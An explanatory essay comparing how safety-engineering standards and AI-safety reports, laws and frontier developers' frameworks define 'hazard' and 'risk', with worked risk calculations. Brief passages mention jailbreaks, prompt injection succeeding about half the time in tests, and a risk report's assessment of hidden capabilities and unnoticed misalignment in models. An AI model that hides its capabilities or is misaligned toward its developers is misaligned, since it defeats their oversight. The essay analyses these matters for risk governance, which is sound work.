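# Hazard and risk: two safety-engineering terms in reports on AI safety

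## What do safety engineers mean by "hazard" and "risk"?

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. An unguarded saw blade is a hazard both on a busy shop floor and in a locked, empty workshop, because it can cut someone. The risk is much lower in the empty workshop because nobody is near the blade.

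Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed "hazard" and "risk" from engineering. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of general-purpose AI by an international group of experts, gives its own definitions, and AI developers use both words in the documents that set out how they will manage dangerous models. Whether the terms suit AI depends a good deal on what they meant in engineering.

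The usual reference for both terms is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for the committees that draft safety standards, so that committees on toys and machine tools, for example, would use the same words with the same meanings. The 2014 edition is the third, and ISO/IEC confirmed it in July 2025.

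### The terms in Guide 51

The current edition defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm". A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a hazardous event is an "event that can cause harm". Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm", and residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures. On the saw, the blade is the hazard, a hand in the blade's path is the hazardous situation, the slip that pushes the hand onto the teeth is the hazardous event, and the cut is the harm.

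The definition of hazard refers to probability only through the word "potential", which covers even very unlikely harm. ISO/IEC can therefore say that all products and systems include hazards and still accept that some are safe, because it defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The two bodies would prefer people to use the word "safe" less. They recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", for example, because readers are likely to take "safety" as a promise that there is no risk.

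The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), already gave hazard its present definition, but it defined risk as the "probable rate of occurrence of a hazard causing harm" together with the degree of severity. That wording is awkward because a hazard such as a blade is an object and does not occur. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999) applied the probability to the harm instead, where it has stayed, and added the term "hazardous situation".

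| Term | 1990 | 1999 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical injury, or damage to health or property | Adds damage to the environment | Drops the word "physical" |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Same | Same |
| Hazardous situation | No entry | Exposure of people, property or the environment to hazards | Same |
| Event | No entry | "Harmful event": a hazardous situation results in harm | "Hazardous event": an event that can cause harm |
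| Risk | Probable rate of "a hazard causing harm", and severity | Combination of the probability and the severity of harm | Same, with a note on what the probability includes |
| Residual risk | No entry | Risk remaining after protective measures | Same in substance |

Replacing "harmful event" with "hazardous event" changed the meaning. The 1999 definition covered only events that resulted in harm, so the guide had no term for a slip that misses the blade by a centimetre. The new term covers that slip because a hazardous event can leave everyone unhurt. ISO/IEC also removed "physical" from the definition of harm. It did not list this among the main changes, but the removal seems to leave room for psychological injury, which a product can cause through words or pictures.

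### From hazard to harm

According to ISO/IEC, the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For example, for a saw to injure someone, a hand has to be in the blade's path, something has to bring the two together, and the person has to fail to pull back in time.

Some invented numbers make the steps easier to follow. Suppose that in any given year there is a 0.1 chance that a hand is in the blade's path, and that if it is, there is a 0.02 chance of injury (a figure that covers both the slip and the failure to pull back). Then

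0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 injuries a year,

or one in 500 years of sawing. Now the owner fits a guard, and the chance of a hand in the path falls to 0.001:

0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 injuries a year,

or one in 50,000 years. The risk has fallen a hundredfold. The blade is exactly as sharp as before, and a hand that did get past the guard would suffer the same cut, so neither the hazard nor the severity has changed. If a worker takes the guard off to clear a jam, the 0.1 is back at once.

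Makers of medical devices divide the probability of harm in the same way. In ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known in the industry as ISO 14971, P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. For the saw, P1 is 0.1 without the guard and 0.001 with it, while P2 is 0.02 in both cases.

ISO's guidance on the standard, which India adopted unaltered as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), works through a longer chain of events involving a 220-volt wire under the cover of an electrical device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01), the cracked insulation falls off (0.1), the user connects the device and turns it on (0.1), and the user removes the cover (0.1). These events are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives P1, the probability that the user faces a live wire, as 0.00001. P2 depends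 on the harm, and is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. Multiplying P1 by P2 gives a probability of one in a million for discomfort, one in ten million for a burn and one in a hundred million for death.

So one hazard has produced three risks. Jos van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, tells manufacturers to assess such cases separately and not to stop at the worst of them, since a milder harm may be so much more probable that it carries the greater risk. (Van Vroonhoven convened the working group responsible for the standard.)

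A chain of events like this can occur even when nothing breaks. A working defibrillator gives the patient an electric shock, and a scalpel has a sharp blade because it is designed to cut. Both examples come from the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. When something does break, harm can be much less likely than the fault. In the live-wire case, the insulation cracks with a probability of 0.01, which is ten thousand times the probability that the user feels even discomfort.

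It can be hard to decide which link in a chain of events to call the hazard, because several may fit the definition. The Johner Institute, which advises medical-device makers, gives the example of a software bug that makes a program display the wrong medicine, which a patient then takes and suffers allergic shock. The bug, the wrong display and the wrong medicine are each a potential source of harm. The institute suggests that a company pick a convention and keep to it. The company could reserve "hazard" for the last link before the hazardous situation, here the wrong medicine, or for the device's outward misbehaviour, here the wrong display. ISO leaves this choice to the manufacturer. It also allows different choices of hazardous situation, so one analysis may use a cover left off a high-voltage terminal and another a person's contact with the terminal. ISO's standard for occupational safety,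 as the EU Agency for Railways (ERA) reproduces it in *Hazard*, allows circumstances with the potential for exposure to count as hazards too. A systems-theoretic school uses the word for a state of a whole system.

Engineers can argue about where along the causal chain the hazard lies, but under any of these conventions it is distinct from the harm at the end of the chain and from the probability of that harm. The Johner Institute's list of doubtful hazards includes "possibility of a burn", which is not a hazard because a burn is a harm and a possibility is a probability.

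### What "combination" means

In the saw example, multiplying 0.1 by 0.02 combines two probabilities into a third. The "combination" in the definition of risk is a later step, which combines that third probability with the severity of the cut.

One way to include severity is to multiply the probability of an injury by the number of workdays lost to it, which gives an expected loss. The definition of risk allows this but does not require it, and the result loses information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one machine has a 0.1 chance a year of causing the loss of one workday, and another has a one-in-a-million chance a year of an explosion that causes a town to lose 100,000 workdays. The expected loss is 0.1 days a year in both cases, but a manufacturer might reasonably accept the first machine and refuse to build the second.

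In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, ISO therefore advises analysing probability and severity separately and plotting each risk on a chart with one along each axis. The sample chart in van Vroonhoven has five levels of probability, from improbable to frequent, and four of severity, from minor to fatal. Each cell belongs to one of three zones: negligible, worth further reduction, or unacceptable. The chart removes the need to multiply levels such as "occasional" and "critical", which are not numbers. Splitting probability into P1 and P2 is optional.

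Other engineers and regulators define the terms differently. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), from Britain's Office for Product Safety & Standards, defines risk as "a function of the level of a hazard" and the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm. The level of a hazard includes the severity of the harm and the number of people it could affect. This definition is close to Guide 51's, except that Guide 51 treats severity as a direct component of risk rather than as part of the hazard's level. A note under the same *Lexicon* entry describes risk differently, as "an event that can have negative impact".

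Keeping the parts separate is most useful when nobody can estimate the probability. ISO's examples in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition include software failure, sabotage, and new, poorly understood hazards. In these cases, the manufacturer is to evaluate the risk on severity alone and concentrate on preventing the hazardous situation or stopping it from leading to harm. If only one of P1 and P2 is unknown, the manufacturer can set it to 1 to get an upper bound. For the guarded saw, setting an unknown P2 to 1 gives at most 0.001 injuries a year, which may be all the owner needs to know.

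### Remove, guard, warn

When a risk is too high, ISO/IEC prescribe an order for reducing it. Designers first try to make the product inherently safe, ideally by removing the hazard. If that is not reasonably possible or does not reduce the risk enough, they add guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last, and ISO/IEC forbid using it as a substitute for the other measures. A rougher version of this order already existed in 1990.

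The reason, drawn from experience, is that a protective feature built into the design is likely to keep working, whereas even good guards fail or are bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. A furniture maker who buys timber ready-cut has no blade in the workshop, and so no safeguard to maintain. A guard has to stay in place, and a warning sign only helps if someone reads it and acts on it. In the earlier calculation, the guard and the sign reduce the 0.1 and the 0.02, and both figures can rise again.

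"Remove" is a slight simplification, since inherently safe design also covers changes that only reduce the risk, such as using a slower blade. Removing one hazard can also introduce another. For example, a workshop that replaces its saw with a laser cutter removes the hazard of the teeth but adds the hazard of the beam. ISO/IEC ask for care that a measure against one risk does not create another that is intolerable.

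### The rival definition in ISO 31000

Many professional risk managers outside safety engineering use a different definition. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, which gives guidelines for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good. For the furniture maker, an unexpected rise or fall in the price of oak is a risk in this sense, even though it injures nobody.

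ISO 31000 does not define "hazard". For much of what that word would cover, it uses "risk source", an element which "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". ISO's separate vocabulary of risk management, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" and adds that a hazard can be a risk source. An event can also be a risk source, as can the decision to take or pass up an opportunity. The saw blade is both a hazard and a risk source, while the oak market is only a risk source.

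The two traditions measure risk more similarly than their definitions suggest. The same vocabulary defines "level of risk" as a combination of consequences and their likelihood, which for harmful consequences is nearly what Guide 51 means by risk. The traditions differ more over whose losses count. Guide 51 starts from injury to people and damage to property or the environment, whoever suffers it, whereas ISO 31000 starts from an organisation's objectives and counts a bystander's injury only when it affects those objectives. ISO softens this by tying objectives to the needs of "interested parties", who include anyone a decision affects, but the organisation still sets the objectives.

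The standards bodies did not intend the broader vocabulary to replace the older one. BSI's *Risk management* (2002), a forerunner of the current vocabulary, advised using Guide 51 for safety aspects. The broader definition may change, because ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 31000, *Risk management*. Comments on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026.

French speakers have a further difficulty because they use one word, *risque*, for both risk and hazard. IEC's *risk* (2013), an entry in the commission's multilingual vocabulary, notes that *risque* also denotes the potential source of harm. This is the normal usage when the word has a qualifier. For "cutting hazard" and "fire hazard", IEC gives *risque de coupure* and *risque d'incendie*. Translating these word for word as "cutting risk" and "fire risk" makes a reference to a source of harm, such as a blade, look like a statement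 about probability.

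## How does the International AI Safety Report use the two words?

The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review of advanced AI that governments agreed to support at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An independent team writes it, with advice from a panel representing about 30 countries and several international organisations, including the European Union and the United Nations. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and does not recommend specific policies.

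An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May of that year. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out the following January with contributions from 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026 with guidance from more than 100 experts. They narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out several topics covered in the first edition, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts.

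### What the glossaries define

The interim version defined "risk" but not "hazard", which has no entry in its glossary. Bengio called risk the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, almost exactly as in Guide 51, but added that this "technically includes both positive and negative outcomes". That remark does not fit the definition, because a harm cannot be a positive outcome. It would fit ISO 31000, where the effect of uncertainty can be good. The nearest term to "hazard" in the text is a technology's "risk surface", which means all the ways it can cause harm through accidents or malicious use. The interim version also used "exposure" for this, although in Guide 51 exposure happens when people, property or the environment meet a hazard.

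In January 2025 Bengio defined a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm". The same wording opens two sections on risk management and appears in the glossary. A year later Bengio and colleagues kept the core of the definition but changed much of the surrounding text.

| Term | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | No entry | An event or activity that could cause harm. Examples of harm: loss of life, injury, social disruption, environmental damage | Same core. Examples of harm: loss of life, injury |
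| Risk | Probability and severity of harm from developing or deploying AI | Adds harm from the use of AI | Probability and severity of a harm, with no mention of AI |
| Risk factor | Something that can increase "downstream risks" | Something that can increase the risks of an AI system | Something that can increase the likelihood or severity of harm |
| Vulnerability | No entry | No entry | A weakness or flaw that a malicious actor could exploit to cause harm |
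| Safety of an AI system | Prevention of AI-related harms, or protection against them | Avoiding harmful outputs | Being unlikely to cause harm |

None of the glossaries has an entry for "harm", so the examples under "hazard" are the best clue to what the report counts as one. The 2026 edition drops two of the four examples, environmental damage and social disruption, without explaining why. Dropping environmental damage fits that edition's narrower scope, but dropping social disruption does not, because the edition still has sections on jobs and human autonomy, where the harm is usually neither death nor injury. The words "such as" keep the list open, so the definition still covers a collapse in employment, but a reader who looks up "hazard" in the 2026 edition will think first of death and injury. Neither version mentions damage to property, which Guide 51 includes and which a cyberattack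 can easily cause.

Dropping AI from the definition of risk removed a small contradiction. The 2025 glossary defines a risk as the probability and severity of a harm that arises from AI. It also defines "marginal risk" as the risk that a model adds to a baseline, such as "a comparable risk posed by existing non-AI technology". But under the 2025 definition of risk, non-AI technology cannot pose one. Analysts need a definition that covers non-AI technology, because they can only work out how much a model adds to the danger of a home-made pathogen if they have some idea of the danger from textbooks and search engines.

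The new wording for risk factors is also an improvement, because it names the two quantities that a factor can raise. The 2025 report gives weak guardrails as an example, and the 2026 report gives poor cybersecurity. Both mainly raise the probability of harm, as a missing guard does on a saw.

The change to the definition of "safety" is less successful, because the 2026 version leaves out severity. A system that is "unlikely to cause harm" may still cause a catastrophe in the rare case where it does cause harm. Guide 51 avoids this problem by defining safety in terms of risk, which includes severity.

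### Is an unused capability a hazard?

Guide 51's "potential source of harm" can be an object, such as a saw blade. The Report defines a hazard as an event or activity, so sawing and the slip of a hand are hazards, but the blade in the locked workshop is not. The Report's "hazard" is closer to Guide 51's "hazardous event".

This matters more for AI than for saws, because much of the worry is about things that models could do but nobody has yet made them do. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an instalment between the two editions, describes such a case. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. An engineer using Guide 51 would call the suspected capability a hazard, but in the Report's terms it is hard to say what the hazard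 was, since the feared event had not happened.

One way to try to fix the definition is to broaden "activity" to include training or releasing a model. But developers train and release harmless models too, and the dangerous ones differ in their capabilities. A thief could also copy an unreleased model from a server, where the only activity is storage.

The other way is to count possible events as hazards, so that the hazard is the misuse that might occur. This is the more natural reading, and it works well enough for listing concerns, but less well for choosing a safeguard. The *Second Key Update* describes developers who remove harmful knowledge from the training data, so that the model never acquires the capability, and developers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests even though it has the knowledge. Guide 51 would treat the first measure as removing a hazard, or at least trying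 to, and the second as fitting a guard. If the hazard is the misuse itself, both measures make the hazard less likely, and the vocabulary no longer shows why one of them might outlast the other.

The International AI Safety Report shows a clear understanding of the difference between hazard and risk. The interim version has a heading on "removing hazardous capabilities", which uses the adjective in Guide 51's sense, and in 2025 Bengio remarks that assessing a capability is not a full risk assessment. But the report's use of the noun "hazard" does not cover capabilities.

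The Report's other terms only partly fill the gap. "Risk factor" covers capabilities, because they can increase the likelihood or severity of harm. But it also covers weak guardrails and poor cybersecurity, so it does not distinguish a source of harm from inadequate protection against it. "Vulnerability" fits worse, because the 2026 glossary reserves it for weaknesses and flaws. A model that answers virology questions correctly is not flawed in that respect, any more than a scalpel is flawed for being sharp. The flaw would be in the safeguards, for example if a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") gets the model to answer a request it should refuse.

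Even the meaning of "vulnerability" shifts slightly between publications. The 2026 entry requires a malicious actor. The *Second Key Update*, published three months earlier, has a diagram that shows safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese and labels each hole a "vulnerability in defence layer". According to the accompanying text, safeguards prevent malfunctions as well as misuse, so something can pass through a hole without an attacker. The diagram has the label "risk threats" at one side of the cheese, where an engineer would probably write "hazards".

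### How the text uses "hazard"

The 2025 text often departs from its own definition, sometimes for the better. Bengio opens the section on risk assessment by calling the assessment of AI systems for hazards integral to risk management, and adds that scientists study hazards both during development and after deployment. Here a hazard seems to be something in the system that an evaluator can look for before anything goes wrong, as in Guide 51. The passage on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe) also follows the engineers' order, in which the developer identifies hazards, then models how they could lead to harm, then evaluates the countermeasures.

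Elsewhere in the same edition, hazards are things that AI systems do. Bengio mentions the harmful behaviours that systems have shown in use, calls them "these hazards", and lists them: helping malicious users, leaking private information, and producing hateful or inaccurate content. These are events, so they fit the Report's definition. Medical-device makers may likewise reserve "hazard" for a product's outward misbehaviour. Only the leak fits awkwardly, because it is already a harm to the person whose information has got out.

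The interim version and the 2025 edition of the Report both say that component failures can lead to "system-level hazards" such as aircraft crashes and nuclear meltdowns. A crash fits the Report's definition of a hazard because it is an event that can cause harm, but engineers would usually call it an accident. They look for hazards to find something before the accident that someone can still change. The systems-theoretic school treats a hazard as a state of the whole system, which might be two aircraft flying too close together.

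The meltdown is a better example, because a reactor core can melt without releasing radioactivity beyond the plant. Bengio notes in the interim version that nuclear operators have to keep the estimated chance of such a release below one in a million. This limit applies to the release, which would come after the meltdown.

The crash example could mislead AI developers into listing catastrophes as hazards and omitting the conditions that produce them. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues kept the phrase "system-level hazards" but dropped the crash example. Their glossary also distinguishes hazards from accidents by describing systems-theoretic process analysis as a "hazard analysis method" for identifying how interactions within a system cause accidents.

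Neither full edition separates lists of hazards from lists of risks. The 2025 edition describes "taxonomies of hazards" that list "risk categories". The examples include a model's memorisation of its training data, which can lead to breaches of copyright and privacy, and malicious use such as writing malware. The same edition classifies one benchmark, from the organisation MLCommons, under both words. The 2026 edition refers to "risk and hazard taxonomies", which also list risk categories.

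Most such entries are hazards in Guide 51's terms, because a category like "memorisation" is listed without a probability or severity. Calling it a risk category matters little as long as the list is used as a starting point for further work, which is how both editions present it. It would become a problem if someone took a long list as evidence of a large risk.

### How the text uses "risk"

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues say that risk management aims to reduce "the likelihood and severity of risks", and the 2025 report has similar phrases. "Risks" here clearly means bad things that may happen, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. The glossary defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which would make no sense in this sentence, but this usage is common and it would be pedantic to object.

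The two senses sometimes lead to different claims. Both editions warn against reading too much into a clean result from a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The 2025 edition says the risks that a red team misses are not necessarily "unlikely", while the 2026 edition says they are not necessarily "low". Only the newer wording covers an event that is unlikely but still carries a high risk because it would kill many people.

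"Risk identification" is another phrase that depends on the looser sense. Both editions define it as "finding, recognising, and describing risks", which is the language of the ISO 31000 family. Under Guide 51, engineers first identify hazards and then estimate the risk from each. By the Report's own definition, a full description of a risk includes a probability and a severity, but both editions leave those to a later stage. Identification therefore produces a list of possible bad events and their sources. One sentence of the 2025 edition includes "possible hazards" among the "potential risks" to identify, which makes a hazard a kind of risk. This usage will not confuse readers who know ISO 31000, and the Report does warn that standards differ in their terminology.

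The 2025 report's instruction for the next stage is harder to excuse. It says to determine the likelihood and severity of "the harm, hazard, or unintended outcome in question", but a hazard and the harm it leads to can have very different probabilities, as the cracked insulation and the burn did in the live-wire example.

In the *Second Key Update*, Bengio and colleagues discuss prompt injection, an attack that uses specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards. Developers reported that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. A successful attack is an event that can cause harm, so it is a hazard by the Report's definition, and its likelihood in those tests was about 0.5. The likelihood of harm also depends on who attacks, what the model can do for them and whether they carry out their plan, none of which the success rate measures. An evaluator who recorded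 0.5 would therefore have followed the 2025 instruction exactly but still not know the risk.

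## How do frontier AI frameworks, standards and laws use the two words?

The International AI Safety Report only informs policy, but developers have to follow laws and their own written policies. The wording of these can affect which models get extra safeguards.

### Laws and official definitions

Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk by probability and severity, as Guide 51 does. The Act does not define "hazard". For the most powerful general-purpose models it has a separate term, "systemic risk", which depends much less on probability. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The amount of computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, so a model can be classified this way before anyone has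 estimated the probability of any harm. In safety-engineering terms, the Act selects models by suspected hazard, which is a sensible way to choose the ones to examine.

Providers of these models can show that they comply by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which separates sources of systemic risk from estimates of it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of where AI practice and established risk management disagree, describes the Code. The sources include capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks; propensities, such as a tendency to make things up; and "affordances", which are roughly what a model's tools and permissions allow it to do. The estimate may be a word such as "critical", a cell in a chart of probability against impact, or a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. The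 Code's sources and estimates therefore correspond to hazard and risk, although the sources also include a model's context, much of which an engineer would count as exposure.

California's SB 53 (2025) sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a "catastrophic risk" but not for its probability. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. On probability, the law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation.

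The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "hazard" in a different sense. Its 2024 definitions call an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm an "AI incident", and an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident an "AI hazard". If a chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine, this is an AI hazard if a pharmacist notices the error in time, and an AI incident if the patient takes the dose and falls ill. Guide 51 would call the wrong recommendation a hazardous event in both cases. Under Guide 51, a saw blade is also still a hazard after it has cut someone, whereas the OECD reclassifies a hazard as an incident once harm occurs. This usage suits the OECD because it runs a public monitor that has to sort reports by whether harm occurred.

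Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), who catalogued the dangers of general-purpose AI for the writers of standards, prefer "risk source", the term from the ISO 31000 family, to "hazard". Ziosi and colleagues use both terms. They define a hazard as a type of risk source with an inherent property, condition or state that can cause harm, as high voltage does. Poor data and unclear authority over decisions are risk sources but not hazards, because they are not harmful in themselves. A dangerous capability seems to fit "hazard" well enough, so "risk source" is most useful for faults in an organisation.

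Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed an earlier scheme in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), with the notional formula

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

For example, the hazard might be a model that can write malicious software, the exposure might be the number of hospitals that attackers can reach with it, and the vulnerability might be the share of those hospitals with outdated computers. The formula is useful for showing that updating the computers reduces the risk without changing the model. But "hazard" has no unit here, and Guide 51 does not treat a hazard as a quantity.

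### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In a frontier safety framework, a developer states which measures it will take when its models reach set thresholds. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, and a risk threshold is a limit on how probable and how severe a harm may be. Under a US aviation risk threshold reported by Ziosi and colleagues, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

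AI developers mostly use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often leave out outside factors, such as who the attackers are. The 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning about capability assessments also applies to this use of thresholds.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks both used capability thresholds. OpenAI's "High" level covered capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" level covered those that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI quantified severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but not its probability. Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" marked the points at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Risk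 managers would call that inherent risk, the risk before any protective measures.

Anthropic has partly moved away from this approach. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy matched each capability level with the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July combines capability thresholds with regular risk assessments. Its main text never uses "hazard", and a footnote explains "catastrophic risk" only as the risk of the most severe potential harms.

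The policy's central table lists "capability or usage" thresholds, although the table's introduction calls them "risk thresholds". One covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. That ability is a hazard in Guide 51's sense. Another covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. This threshold describes something closer to a hazardous situation, because the same system would not meet it in a sealed test environment.

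Another column of the table, which gives recommendations for the whole industry, comes closer to a risk threshold. For the weapons capability, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This wording covers both probability and severity but gives no number for either. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unless its competitors do too.

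Under the same policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the residual risk from its models. Anthropic says these reports "quantify risk", but its August *Risk Report* (2026) gives its main conclusions in words. On misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, the report argues that models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, the report judges that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

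This resembles the chain of events in the live-wire example, except that it begins with a hazard that may not exist. Anthropic has to estimate the probability that it does, which is unnecessary for a hazard such as a saw blade.

Risk ratings given in words are hard for outsiders to check. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but these words do not show the size of the change. Anthropic's February risk report also rated the risk from automated AI research "very low". *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating.

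A model can cross a capability threshold while the estimated risk from it is low. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is an early warning, which should come while the risk is still low.

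In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not appear to meet the threshold. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so even a capability threshold can depend on a forecast.

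Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, looked for explicit risk thresholds in the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework. They scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and their practice may be better or worse.

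One of the twelve, the chipmaker NVIDIA, does use numbers. Its framework scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by likelihood, severity and observability, meaning how easily people would notice the problem. NVIDIA uses the two words much as an engineer would, scoring the hazard to estimate the risk. The maximum of 64 is consistent with multiplying three scores of up to 4. On such a scale, a rare catastrophe (1 for likelihood, 4 for severity) ties with a frequent nuisance (4 and 1) if both are equally easy to notice. The scores can rank problems roughly, but a score of 32 does not mean twice the risk of a score of 16.

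### How a hazard becomes a risk estimate

To estimate a risk in units such as deaths or dollars a year, analysts start with a scenario. In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick described risk as a triplet: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues apply this to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They first set out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimate likelihood and severity. They call capabilities "sources of risks, not risks themselves", so a capability score is only an input to the risk model.

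The nuclear industry has long worked this way and calls the method probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers draw fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow a first failure forward to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues describe several adaptations of the method to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, work forward from a model's capabilities and backward from possible harms. Rodriguez and colleagues break a cyberattack into stages and estimate how much an AI model reduces the attacker's costs at the hardest stages.

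AI developers often call this kind of work "threat modelling", which can confuse security engineers. In cybersecurity, the phrase means identifying threats to a system, whereas AI developers tend to mean identifying threats that an AI system poses.

An example with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose that 200 people a year want to carry out a certain cyberattack, and 10% of them try to use a particular AI model. Of these, 5% get past its safeguards, and 2% of that smaller group succeed only because of the model. Each successful attack costs its victims $50 million.

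| Step | With safeguards | Without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers a year | 200 | 200 |
| Try to use the model (10%) | 20 | 20 |
| Get its help (5% with safeguards, all without) | 1 | 20 |
| Succeed only because of it (2%) | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Expected loss a year, at $50 million each | $1 million | $20 million |

The model has the same capability in both columns, but the risk is 20 times higher without safeguards. The model causes one extra attack every two and a half years on average without them, compared with one every 50 years with them. This is the model's marginal risk, because it excludes attackers who would have succeeded anyway.

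The steps also need different kinds of evidence. A capability test can help estimate the 2%, and a red team can help with the 5%, but an analyst would need police or intelligence sources to estimate the 200 would-be attackers.

According to The Next Web, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. This left 133 million chats without that protection but did not change what the models could do. To estimate the resulting risk, an analyst would also need to know how many of the contractors wanted a biological weapon, and there may well have been none.

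### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

An analyst has to find the risk sources before estimating anything. Ziosi and colleagues describe established techniques for this, such as applying prompts like "no", "more" and "less" to a process and asking what each deviation would do. These techniques suit a chemical plant, where the parts and their functions are known. But a general-purpose model has no fixed function to deviate from, and its effects depend on what other people build with it. Developers' frameworks focus on capabilities and, to a lesser extent, propensities. They are less systematic about tools, access and the setting in which people use a model, although these can greatly change the risk.

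Estimating likelihood is harder still, partly because there are few past incidents to count, especially rare and severe ones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that databases of AI incidents often rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable ones. Test results can change with small differences in the wording of a prompt, and many safeguards are too new to have a track record. Analysts can ask experts for estimates instead, but nobody has studied in much depth how well this works for frontier AI. Giving the likelihood as a precise figure can also hide these uncertainties.

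In the cyberattack example, errors in the three percentages multiply. If each percentage could be three times too high or too low, the expected loss with safeguards could be anywhere from about $37,000 to $27 million a year. The upper end is higher than the original estimate for having no safeguards.

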